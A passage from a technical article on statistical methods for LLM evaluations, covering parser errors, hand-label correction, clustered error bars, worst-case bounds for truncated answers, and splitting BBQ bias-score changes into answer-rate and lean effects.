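If the intervention changes only the layout, p stays the same but m and f may not. With m₀ and f₀ for the control condition and m₁ and f₁ for the treated one, the study then measures an effect of

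−p(m₁ − m₀) + (1 − p)(f₁ − f₀),

although the true effect is zero. Suppose the model is right on 70% of items in both conditions, and the parser misses 5% of right answers in the control condition and 15% in the treated one. The measured accuracies are 66.5% and 59.5%, a false loss of seven points.

Parser errors can also make a real effect look smaller. Temkit's first parser had twelve patterns for "no" and ten for "yes", and it checked for "no" first, so hedged responses tended to count as "no". Temkit then applied a symmetric parser to the saved responses, which moved 1,643 of them from "no" to "yes" and increased the estimated effect from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations. The old parser had counted too many baseline responses as "no", which made the baseline look more like the treated condition.

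The largest formatting effect appears in a training study, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model debate mathematics problems, then trained the model to favour reasoning that agreed with the majority. The trained model is the treated condition. Their standard parser accepted only boxed answers, and they limited responses to 256 tokens.

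On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, training raised a two-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 3.8% to 63.4%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the starting score suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered it. Samanta and colleagues rescored the responses with a relaxed parser that also accepted phrases such as "The answer is A". Before training, 38.8% of responses had the right answer in the wrong format, and after training only 0.6% did. With the relaxed parser, accuracy therefore rises from 42.6% to 64.0%. Formatting accounts for 38.2 points of the original 59.6-point gain, and the other 21.4 points remain under the relaxed parser.

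Formatting mattered less on other tests. For example, a three-billion-parameter Llama model gained 17.0 points on MathQA, and only 3.0 of them came from formatting.

Even the 21.4 points may not all come from better reasoning. The untrained Qwen model hit the token limit on 74.8% of the CommonsenseQA items, and Samanta and colleagues attribute 18.6 points of the gain to finishing more often. They credit the other 41.0 points to better reasoning, but that figure still includes the gain from formatting. If the gains from finishing and formatting do not overlap, they total 56.8 points, which leaves 2.8 for better reasoning. They probably overlap somewhat, because the relaxed parser can find an answer in a response that stopped before the box. On these figures, better reasoning accounts for between 2.8 and 21.4 points. For someone who will use the model with the strict parser and the 256-token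 limit, however, the relevant all-items effect is the full 59.6 points.

### Correcting parser errors with hand labels

A relaxed parser makes mistakes of its own, and nobody can check thousands of outputs by hand. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), on the use of machine-made labels in statistics, notes that treating such labels as if they were observed can bias both an estimate and its stated uncertainty. A small hand-labelled sample can correct this. The method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is called prediction-powered inference. For each condition, the corrected accuracy is

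θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/M) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

Ŷ is the score based on the parser's answer, and Y is the score based on a person's reading of the same output. The first average covers all N runs and is the usual accuracy figure. The second covers the M runs that someone has checked and estimates the parser's average error. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(Ŷ − Y)/M + σ²(Ŷ)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

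In the example of the false seven-point loss, suppose each condition has 1,000 items with one run each. Without a correction, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −11.2 to −2.8 points and wrongly excludes zero. The researcher then checks 200 random outputs from each condition and finds that the parser missed seven right answers in the control sample and 21 in the treated one. Adding back these errors of 3.5 and 10.5 points gives 70% in both conditions and an effect of zero, plus or minus 6.5 points, assuming the two conditions are independent samples. The interval is wider because the parser's error rate in each condition is estimated from 200 outputs.

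Kartáč and colleagues used this method because they could not ask for boxed answers in a natural conversation. Their parser was another language model, Qwen3 30B, instructed to extract the price, time or other value from each response. They checked 5,760 extractions by hand, 30 for each combination of eight tasks, eight models and three set-ups. The parser's accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 98.8% across tasks. Across models, its accuracy was lowest on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, at 93.5%.

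They corrected each combination of task, model and set-up separately. This is essential for a comparison, because subtracting one overall error rate from both conditions would leave the difference between them unchanged. But 30 labels give only a rough correction. If the parser errs on 3% of outputs, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no errors, in which case the formula makes no correction and adds no uncertainty. Averages over all eight tasks are more reliable than the figure for any one task.

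*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because the machine scores have the same expected value in the labelled sample as in the full set. A sample from the control condition alone cannot correct the treated condition, and neither can a sample of outputs picked because they looked odd. Verma suggests checking some correct, some incorrect and some unparsed outputs, which is a good way to find faults in a parser. To use such a sample for the correction, the researcher must know each output's chance of selection and weight the output accordingly. *Beyond Hard Labels* describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, for samples drawn with known probabilities.

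A refinement reduces the parser's influence when its scores are poor. It multiplies every Ŷ in the formula by

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and with λ = 0 the estimate is simply the average of the hand labels. The person checking can also note whether each output contains an answer at all. Putting that record in place of Y, and the parser's S in place of Ŷ, gives a corrected answer rate.

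### Paired and clustered error bars

Repeated runs of one item are not independent, because a hard item tends to be hard every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers into one standard error as if each came from a new question. The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each item within each condition and subtract. For the all-items effect, let Dᵢ be item i's average of S·Y in the treated condition minus its average in the control condition. The estimated effect is D̄, the mean of Dᵢ over the n items, and its standard error is

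SE = √(Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

Repeats make each Dᵢ more precise, but they do not increase n.

Pairing by item also removes the differences in difficulty that both conditions share. In the earlier example with 200 items, the intervention turned 24 right answers wrong, all on hard items, and changed no other item's score. The effect is −12 points, with a paired standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from about −16.5 to −7.5. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from about −21.7 to −2.3.

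Items can be related to one another as well, for instance when several questions concern the same passage or one question appears in several languages. The differences then need adding up within each group c before squaring:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (Dᵢ − D̄))²).

Miller gives the example of one model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage raised the score's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Underestimating the standard error appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

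The design effect gives a quick estimate of how much information correlated observations contain. If each item has m observations and ρ is the correlation between observations of the same item, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Temkit had 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. Each observation summarized ten runs of one model with one kind of conversation history. The intra-item correlation was only 0.066, but with so many observations per item the design effect is 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7. Dividing 8,387 by 9.7 gives about 864 effective observations, which Temkit reports as roughly 870. More observations of the same 63 items could never raise the effective number above 63/0.066, or about 955, so exceeding that would require new items.

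The formula is useful for planning but does not replace a clustered interval. It implies that Temkit's error bars should be about three times as wide as they would be if the observations were independent. When Temkit resampled whole items, the interval for the overall effect of −0.17 was −0.21 to −0.13, only about twice as wide. Clustering still affected the conclusion for content moderation, one of the three subjects tested. The ordinary test gave a corrected p-value below one in ten million, but the interval from resampled items was −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

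For single right-or-wrong runs, the correlation is usually much higher than 0.066. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Ten runs on each of 200 items then have a design effect of 4 and estimate the average score as precisely as 500 independent runs. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but further runs can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

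Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many pairs of models that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the standard error of a typical difference was about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeats together reduced it to 1 or 2 points. The same items are likely to be hard for two versions of the same model, so an intervention study should benefit at least as much, unless the intervention has very different effects on different items.

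Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model's choices less random, but it is a poor substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always answers a question correctly if its chance of success was above one half, and always fails if it was below. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

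Item averages do not work for some quantities, such as the answered-only comparison, where the number of scorable runs differs between items and some items have none in one of the conditions. The researcher can then bootstrap the estimate by drawing items at random with replacement, recomputing the estimate from all runs of the drawn items in both conditions, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the items come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups, as in the steering study by Bonás and colleagues, who kept all translations and repeated responses of related scenarios together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides comparisons that pair runs by question and cluster repeated runs.

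## Counting every item and bounding the missing answers

### Computing the all-items effect

The all-items effect, the difference in mean S·Y between conditions, is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. It includes every run, so the estimate is not biased if hard items go unanswered more often. It requires only that both conditions cover the same items, or that the researcher assigned items to conditions at random.

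The 36.2-point loss from thinking on GSM8K at 512 tokens has a 95% interval of about 33.2 to 39.2 points when the two modes are treated as separate samples. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Another thinking run by Nie and colleagues with the same limit had an accuracy of 65.2%, which would make the loss 27.9 points. The difference may be because one of their two scripts gave truncated thinking runs 32 extra tokens to state an answer.

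The parser matters even more. If every truncated run counts as wrong, whatever number the parser found in it, thinking accuracy is 37.0% (0.374 × 99.0%) and the loss is about 56 points. Without the last-number fallback, accuracy is under 6%, which is consistent with a rule that accepts only an explicit "Final answer" marker, since 6.1% of thinking runs had one and 93.8% of those were right. But in a 200-item pilot at the same limit, only 1.5% of non-thinking runs had the marker. Applying this rule to both modes would put thinking about four points ahead, because the marker appears more often in thinking runs.

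The effect is also specific to one token limit. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1,187 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The items came from five non-mathematical tasks, such as working out dates and tracking objects as they change places.

| Token limit | Non-thinking accuracy | Thinking accuracy | Effect of thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.9% | 16.6% | −33.3 |
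| 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% | −20.6 |
| 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% | −1.4 |
| 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% | +11.0 |

Each row gives a correct all-items effect for its own token limit, but none gives the effect of thinking in general. The effect also differs by task. At 2,048 tokens, scores with thinking were about 30 points higher on questions about dates and 3.7 points lower on judgements about causes.

Scoring missing and wrong answers the same makes sense when the token limit is fixed and a missing answer does as much damage as a wrong one, for instance when a program passes the model's answer straight to the next step. It is less useful when someone can act on a missing answer. Nie and colleagues built a system that first runs an item in non-thinking mode with 256 tokens and makes a second attempt if the run hits the limit. On GSM8K, the system made a second attempt on 148 items but accepted 65 wrong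 answers that finished within the limit. In such a system, truncated runs and wrong answers should be scored differently, because a truncated run uses extra tokens while a wrong answer results in an error.

### Worst-case bounds on the forced-answer effect

Worst-case bounds show how much the missing runs could change the estimate of the forced-answer effect. They are often called Horowitz–Manski bounds, after the two economists who developed them for experiments with missing data.

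Let a be the answer rate in one condition, q the accuracy of the answers given, and x the accuracy that the missing runs would have had with an answer. Accuracy with every answer present is then

a·q + (1 − a)·x.

The data supply a and q. They say nothing about x, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Filling every gap with a wrong answer gives the lowest possible accuracy, a·q, and filling every gap with a right answer gives the highest, a·q + (1 − a). The effect is lowest when the missing treated answers are all wrong and the missing control answers all right, and highest in the opposite case. With subscripts 1 for the treated condition and 0 for the control condition, the bounds are

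lowest: a₁q₁ − a₀q₀ − (1 − a₀)

highest: a₁q₁ − a₀q₀ + (1 − a₁).

The first two terms in each line are the all-items effect with missing answers counted as wrong. The lower bound is below this effect by the missing share of the control condition, and the upper bound is above it by the missing share of the treated condition, so the width of the bounds is the sum of the two shares. Adding test items does not make them narrower. The bounds are also sharp, meaning that they are the shortest possible without additional assumptions (Imai, 2008, *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*).

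The calculation assumes that obtaining the missing answers would not change the existing ones. It doesn't depend on how the missing answers are obtained, so the bounds hold whether the researcher raises the token limit or tells the model to answer at the cut-off.

In the constructed example with 100 easy and 100 hard items, the treated condition is missing 80 of its 200 answers and the untreated condition is missing none, so the bounds run from the all-items loss of 12 points to a gain of 28. They contain both the 12-point forced-answer gain assumed in the example and the answered-only gain of 20. The answered-only figure always falls inside the bounds, because it is the effect that would result if the missing runs in each condition were exactly as accurate as the answered ones.

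Suppose we treat the truncated thinking runs on GSM8K at 512 tokens as missing and ignore the numbers the parser extracted from them. The 37.4% of runs that finished contribute 37.0 points of accuracy, and the other 62.6% could add between 0 and 62.6 points. Thinking accuracy therefore lies between 37.0% and 99.6%. Non-thinking accuracy was 93.1%, so the effect lies between −56.1 and +6.5 points. The 0.3% of non-thinking runs that did not finish could move each end of this range by at most 0.3 points.

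At 256 tokens, many items in both modes have no finished answer. Thinking accuracy could be anywhere from 1.4% to 100%. In non-thinking mode, 1,106 of the 1,319 items have a correct finished answer and 148 have no finished answer, so accuracy is between 83.9% and 95.1%. The effect is therefore between −93.7 and +16.1 points.

The run with a 2,048-token limit is a check on the bounds at 512 tokens. In that run, 92.8% of thinking runs finished and accuracy was 93.1%, level with non-thinking mode. The effect was therefore about zero, which is inside the 512-token bounds and much closer to the upper end. If 99.0% of the finished runs were correct, as at 512 tokens, the bounds at 2,048 tokens would run from about −1.2 to +6.0 percentage points.

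### Unreadable verdicts in the AMEL study

Even a few missing answers can matter, as in Temkit's study of how earlier verdicts in a conversation shift the next one, called AMEL after the "accumulated message effect". Each of 12 models from five providers was asked for a yes-or-no verdict on 63 test items: whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. In the control condition, the model saw only the item. In the treated conditions, the item followed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, with verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit repeated each combination ten times at temperature 1 and had 84,088 responses after removing duplicates.

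For each combination, the bias score is the share of responses giving a target verdict after the history minus the share giving it without a history. The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" otherwise. The average score was −0.054, or −0.17 standard deviations (d). Temkit describes the result as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, although a negative score means a shift away from the target.

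The analysis excluded 5,965 responses (7.09%) because the parser could not extract a verdict from them, so the d of −0.17 compares only responses with a readable verdict. The unreadable share was 9.71% without a history, 6.29% after mostly-no histories, 7.38% after mostly-yes histories and 6.96% after balanced ones. Most of the unreadable responses came from Qwen3 30B (28.4% of its responses) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%), and many were unreadable because they hedged with phrases such as "This depends on". DeepSeek V4 Flash had four unreadable responses out of 8,190.

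Leaving out Opus did not change the overall d. Temkit then filled in the target verdict for every unreadable control response and the opposite verdict for every unreadable treated response, and next tried the reverse. d ranged from −0.32 to −0.03 across these extremes, so the missing 7% of answers could nearly double the effect or remove most of it.

Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every unreadable response would have to push the result in the same direction, and concludes that the sign of the effect is secure but its size is not. The shares of missing answers with and without a history add up to about 17 points, so full worst-case bounds on the average score should be about 17 points wide, roughly three times the average shift of 5.4 points. A range that wide staying on one side of zero would be a little surprising, so the sign is also worth checking against the released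 data.

### Narrowing the bounds

In the worst case, x, the accuracy of the missing runs, can be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming a narrower range for x gives narrower bounds, and the reader can see which assumption narrowed them.

On GSM8K, 31.8% of the truncated thinking runs were right when the parser took the last number. If letting them finish would not lower that share, x is at least 0.318 and the lowest possible effect rises from −56.1 to −36.2. This assumption seems safe on average, though it doesn't hold for every item. In one series of thinking runs, 900 items were right for at least one of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, but only about 860 were right at 512. For the other 40 or so, a longer trace had replaced a right number with a wrong one.

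To set an upper limit on x, the researcher might assume that runs go missing on harder items and so would be no more accurate than the runs with answers. If only the treated condition has missing answers, the answered-only figure is then the top of the range. That lowers the upper bound from +28 to +20 in the constructed example, but only from +6.5 to +5.9 on GSM8K, where finished thinking runs were almost always right. Imai analyses a similar assumption, called stochastic dominance, that patients who would survive under either treatment are healthier than those who would survive under only one.

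Data on some of the missing runs can narrow the bounds. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes following up a sample of the missing cases and applying worst-case bounds to whatever is still missing. On GSM8K, about 826 thinking runs were truncated at 512 tokens. Suppose a researcher reran a random 100 of them with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 85 gave a right answer, three gave a wrong one and 12 still did not finish. Then x would lie between 0.85 and 0.97, and the effect between −2.9 and +4.6 points, before sampling error. The width of the effect's range would fall from 62.6 points to 7.5, because the share of runs with no information would be only 12% of 62.6%. The sample has to be random, as with hand labels.

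A person can read a random sample of the unreadable responses, which requires no new runs. Some of the hedged responses in the AMEL study may contain no verdict. Filling in a yes or no for those responses answers a different question, which is what the model would have said if it had been made to choose.

### Finding the tipping point

Tipping-point analysis starts from the conclusion and works backwards. It finds the accuracy that the missing runs would need for the conclusion to change, and then asks whether that accuracy is plausible. If only the treated condition has missing answers, the effect is zero when

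x₁ = (control accuracy − a₁q₁) / (1 − a₁).

For GSM8K at 512 tokens, this is (0.931 − 0.370)/0.626, or 0.896. Thinking mode is worse than non-thinking mode unless about 90% of the truncated runs would have been right. If a researcher would use thinking mode only for a gain of at least three percentage points, 94% of the truncated runs would have to be right.

When both conditions have missing answers, the tipping point depends on how accurate the missing runs would have been in each condition. At 256 tokens, if the missing non-thinking runs would all have been wrong, thinking matches non-thinking when 83.6% of its own missing runs would have been correct. If the missing non-thinking runs would all have been correct, thinking needs 95.0% to match. A table or graph of such pairs lets readers judge which are plausible.

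The method's weak point is judging which accuracies are plausible for the truncated items. When the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, thinking mode caught up. Assuming that the items finished at 512 tokens were still 99.0% correct, the previously truncated ones must have been about 90% correct, which is the break-even accuracy. A researcher with only the 512-token runs might have ruled out 90% because the numbers that the fallback parser took from unfinished traces were only 31.8% correct. That figure was a poor guide to how accurate the model could be with more tokens.

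Baker and Freedman take a related approach in *A simple method for analyzing data from a randomized trial*. They calculate the largest bias to expect if an unobserved yes-or-no trait made missing outcomes differ from observed ones. For a reasoning model, the trait could be whether an item is hard, and the researcher could use earlier runs to judge how strongly difficulty affects both whether a run finishes and how accurate it is.

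### Confidence intervals for bounds

The ends of the range are estimates, since another set of items would give slightly different ones. With repeated runs, the researcher can calculate both ends item by item. For the lower end, item i contributes

Lᵢ = (treated average of S·Y) − (control average of S·Y + 1 − S),

and for the upper end

Uᵢ = (treated average of S·Y + 1 − S) − (control average of S·Y).

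The term 1 − S counts each missing answer as correct. Each bound is then a mean over items, so the paired and clustered standard errors for the all-items effect apply here too.

An interval around the range can be built to cover either the whole range or just the true effect with 95% probability. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) showed that the second kind is shorter. When the range is wide, the true effect can be close to only one end, so sampling error can exclude it on only one side. The whole 5% risk can go to that side. Since nobody knows which side it is, each end gets a margin of 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

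This shortcut fails when the range is narrow. If the missing share is close to zero, errors on both sides matter again, and an interval with 1.645 covers the true value only about 90% of the time. It would also be shorter than the ordinary interval for complete data, as though losing a few answers had made the estimate more precise. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier C vary with the width W of the range. It solves

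Φ(C + W/SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where SE is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C is 1.96 if no answers are missing, about 1.77 if the range is half a standard error wide, 1.68 if it is one standard error wide, and practically 1.645 beyond that.

For GSM8K at 512 tokens, the standard errors are about 1.5 points for the lower bound and 0.7 for the upper bound. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −58.5 to +7.7. Missing answers account for 62.6 of its 66.2 points, so running ten times as many items would hardly shorten it.

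Stoye (2007) pointed out in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that Imbens and Manski's general result assumes, without stating it, that the estimate of the width becomes exceptionally precise as the true width approaches zero. Missing test answers meet this condition because, if the model never fails to answer, the estimated missing share is exactly zero in every sample.

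### When the bounds are wide

Bounds like −56 to +6.5 are wide because the 512-token data leave that whole range possible when the researcher assumes nothing about the truncated runs. A common objection is that such bounds are too wide to use, but the answered-only comparison looks more precise only because it relies on an unstated assumption that those runs would have been 99.0% correct.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision, because often only one end matters. Nie and colleagues compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 200 GSM8K items with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In thinking mode, 147 runs finished, 144 of them with the right answer, and 53 were truncated. If every run had finished, thinking accuracy would therefore have been between 72.0% and 98.5%. Non-thinking accuracy was 98.0%, so the effect of thinking lies between −26.0 and +0.5 points,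 or between −31.5 and +2.7 with sampling error. The range is more than 26 points wide, but it rules out a large gain. Someone choosing a mode for such questions would have little reason to generate the longer traces, even if all 53 truncated runs would have reached the right answer.

Apart from sampling error, the sign of the effect is certain when an all-items loss is larger than the share of answers missing in the treated condition, or an all-items gain is larger than the share missing in the control condition. If 2% of answers are missing in each condition, any all-items loss or gain of more than two points is large enough. Researchers who keep missing answers rare can therefore report worst-case bounds without weakening their conclusions much.

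In other cases the bounds are uninformative. On MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's thinking runs finished, so its accuracy if every run had given an answer could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. No statistical method can recover the effect from those runs without assumptions that largely determine the result, so the practical remedy is to obtain the missing answers from the model.

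## Separating a change in answer rate from a change in the answers

All-items accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy of the answers given. It can fall because the model answers less often, because its answers get worse, or both. Other scores have the same form. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), the share of all questions answered wrongly is the answer rate times the error rate among the answers given. A researcher who knows both factors in each condition can calculate how much each contributed to a change in the score. Unlike worst-case bounds, this calculation needs no values for the missing answers, because it describes only how the score changed.

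### The two factors in BBQ's score

On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, changes in answer rate must be separated from changes in the answers because every item offers an option such as "cannot be determined", which is right on ambiguous items and wrong on the others. In this section, answering means naming one of the two people or groups, so choosing that option counts as not answering, even when it is correct.

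The earlier formula for the ambiguous score, k(2p − 1), follows from BBQ's own definition. Suppose that, on n ambiguous items, the model gives B answers that fit the stereotype and A that go against it, and says "unknown" on the rest. BBQ multiplies the error rate on these items by 2B/(A + B) − 1. Naming anyone is an error here, so the error rate is the answer rate, k = (A + B)/n. With p = B/(A + B), the stereotype share among answers, the score is

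k(2p − 1) = (A + B)/n × (B − A)/(A + B) = (B − A)/n.

The factor 2p − 1, called the "lean" below, is 0 when the answers fit the stereotype as often as they go against it. On items whose text gives the answer, BBQ reports the lean alone.

A reasoning model can get a near-perfect bias score on ambiguous items by rarely naming anyone. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-14B to rely only on the given text and to watch for bias. Its error rate on ambiguous items fell from 1.30% to 0.16%, so its bias score there could not exceed 0.0016 even if every remaining error matched the stereotype. But on items with a determinate answer, its error rate rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because it answered "unknown".

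### The steering audit

Li and colleagues checked how often steering against stereotypes has this side effect. They used 28,824 items in 11 categories and tested five models, though only the three Qwen2.5 models were tested on every category. The steering direction was the average difference in activations between the stereotyped option and the opposite one, and they subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. The models wrote no reasoning or answers. Instead, they counted the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the answer.

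On Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. The lean on determinate items fell by an average of 0.020 across the 11 categories. It fell in eight, rose for age and religion, and did not change for disability. The lean can drop below zero, so a fall does not always mean less bias. It ended up closer to zero in only four of the eight categories where it fell.

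The contrast between 11 and eight categories is not enough to show that abstention produced the improvement, because the two scores cover different items. Dividing each ambiguous score by its answer rate gives the lean among the ambiguous items the model answered, and that lean fell in ten of the 11 categories. In religion, the lean rose from 0.09 to 0.15 while the answer rate fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so the score barely changed (0.075 to 0.072).

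The clearest evidence of harm is that steering moved 20.8% of determinate items to "unknown", almost the same share as on ambiguous items (23.1%). The sample had 250 determinate items from each of six categories. Religion accounts for 208 of the 312 that moved and gender identity for another 82, so the average is a poor estimate for the other four categories. The samples may also be unrepresentative. Only one of the 250 determinate age items moved, but on the full set of age items the share of "unknown" answers rose from zero to 9.4%.

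Two features of the set-up limit how far these results generalize to steering as a whole. The steering was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 54.5% to 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The size of the shift to "unknown" also depended on the scoring rule. On one sample of 600 items, averaging log-probabilities over an option's tokens gave a shift of 20.2 points, while summing them gave 2.1 points.

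Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern. In all six categories tested, its ambiguous score did not change, while its lean on determinate items fell by between 0.085 and 0.464. Its answer rate was also nearly constant in five of the six. By the identity, a constant score and answer rate mean a constant lean on ambiguous items, so in those five categories steering changed the determinate answers but not the balance of the ambiguous ones. In five of the six categories, the lean on determinate items switched to being against the stereotype and ended further from zero than it started.

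Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, found a similar link between bias and abstention with a different intervention, quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Of 50 combinations of model and quantization method, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, and 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often on determinate items. In the most extreme case, a version of SmolLM2 1.7B, biased answers fell by 15.1 points as a share of all items while "unknown" answers rose by 27.3 points, so about 12 points of the increase must have come from answers that were not biased. The pattern depends on the prompt. Both measures kept the same direction under all five prompts tested in only 12 of the 50 combinations.

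### Splitting the change in a score

Let b stand for the lean, with subscripts 0 for the control condition and 1 for the treated one. The change in the ambiguous score can be written in two ways:

k₁b₁ − k₀b₀ = (k₁ − k₀)b₀ + k₁(b₁ − b₀)

k₁b₁ − k₀b₀ = (k₁ − k₀)b₁ + k₀(b₁ − b₀).

In each line, the first term is the part of the change due to answering less often, and the second is the part due to a different lean. Both lines are exact, but they can split the change very differently. In Li and colleagues' socioeconomic status category, steering lowered the answer rate from 89.2% to 54.2% and the lean from 0.418 to 0.037, so the score fell from 0.373 to 0.020, a change of −0.353.

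| Weights | Part from answering less | Part from a different lean | Share from answering less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lean, treated answer rate | −0.146 | −0.207 | 41% |
| Treated lean, control answer rate | −0.013 | −0.340 | 4% |
| Average of the two conditions | −0.080 | −0.273 | 23% |

Withholding answers lowers the score a lot if the answers lean strongly towards the stereotype, and hardly at all if they no longer lean. The first row calculates the effect of withholding answers using the control lean, and the second uses the treated lean. Across all 11 categories, answering less often accounts for 29% of the average fall with the control lean and 10% with the treated lean. Either way, most of the fall in the published ambiguous score on this model came from the change in lean.

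Demographers face the same choice when they compare death rates between populations with different age distributions. Kitagawa proposed the averaged version in 1955, according to the history *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). It treats the two conditions symmetrically, but averaging is still a choice of weights. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers to report the joint effect of both changes as a third term. For socioeconomic status, this gives −0.146 for the answer rate alone, −0.340 for the lean alone and +0.133 for the two together. In Naszodi's data on how often Romanian couples had the same level of education, assigning the joint term to one factor changed the sign of that factor's contribution. When the weights matter this much, a study should report both versions.

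Li and colleagues applied the first version to a simpler score, the stereotype rate, which is the share of all items on which the model picks the stereotyped option. It equals k × p. With age items of both kinds, steering lowered this rate from 0.509 to 0.430, while the stereotype share among answers rose from 0.515 to 0.552. The answer rates implied by these figures are 98.8% and 77.9%, so the two parts are

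(0.779 − 0.988) × 0.515 = −0.108

0.779 × (0.552 − 0.515) = +0.029.

The drop in answer rate accounts for more than the whole fall. The other weights give almost the same split, −0.116 from the answer rate and +0.037 from the stereotype share, because that share changed so little.

For age, the choice of score matters more than the weights. The stereotype rate falls whenever the model withholds stereotyped answers, but BBQ's score stays the same if the model withholds just as many of the opposite kind. The two scores also seem to count stereotyped answers differently. On ambiguous age items, the share of answers that were stereotyped rose from 53% to 61% under the stereotype rate's definition but fell from 68% to 58% under BBQ's, probably because BBQ switches which option counts as stereotyped when a question asks about a good trait instead of a bad one. Researchers therefore have to define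 a stereotyped answer before they can tell whether the answers became more stereotyped.

A prompt can have a similar effect to steering. When Li and colleagues added only an instruction about abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B's "unknown" answers on ambiguous age items rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and its stereotype rate fell from 0.521 to 0.324. The lower answer rate accounts for 58% of that fall with the control weights and 46% with the treated weights. For Mistral-7B, the figures are 82% and 76%.

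Most steering configurations depended less on abstention. Across 99 configurations, the answer-rate part made up a median of 4% of the change in the stereotype rate. It exceeded half the change in 17% of configurations and the entire change in 11%. But larger falls in the reported score tended to accompany larger falls in the answer rate (a rank correlation of 0.64), so a researcher who picks the configuration with the lowest score is likely to pick one that makes the model answer less often.

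### Reweighting to the same mix of questions

The part attributed to different answers also includes any change in which questions the model answers. In the example with easy and hard items, the control weights split the 12-point all-items loss into a 24-point loss from answering less and a 12-point gain from better answers, although only the mix of answered items had changed.

Reweighting removes this difference in accuracy if the researcher knows each item's type. Giving easy and hard items equal weight, as in the control condition, makes the treated accuracy 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, the same as the control accuracy.

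Li and colleagues did this for the lean on determinate items, with question templates as the types. A template is a fixed wording that BBQ fills with different people or details to produce many items. Let A₀ be the set of items answered without steering. The corrected lean is

b̂ = Σₜ wₜ · b₁ₜ, with wₜ = |A₀ ∩ t| / |A₀|,

where b₁ₜ is the lean of the steered answers within template t, and the weight wₜ is that template's share of the answers given without steering. In the sample they used, the lean was 0.029 without steering and 0.115 with it, an apparent worsening of 0.086. Reweighting lowered the steered figure to 0.068 and the worsening to 0.039. A changed mix of templates therefore explains about 55% of the apparent harm.

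These figures are too imprecise to show whether steering made the remaining answers more stereotyped at all. When Li and colleagues resampled the items, the corrected lean ranged from −0.296 to +0.301 and was above zero in only 66 of 100 samples. Reweighting also cannot handle a template that has no steered answers left, because there is no b₁ₜ to weight. The researcher has to drop such a template or merge it with a similar one, and either choice changes the question mix being compared.

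### Selection within templates

Neither the split nor the reweighting shows what the intervention did to the answers. For example, *When the Top Answer Decides* tested a confidence gate, which lets an application act on an answer only if the model gives it a high enough probability (at least two thirds when there are three options). On ambiguous gender questions, the gate kept 212 of the 347 answers in which IBM's model granite-switch named a person. The stereotype share among them rose from 76% to 85%, because stereotyped answers more often passed the threshold. BBQ's score would fall by about 18%. Although the gate changed none of the answers, the split with the control weights attributes a 39% fall to answering less and a 21% rise to a different lean.

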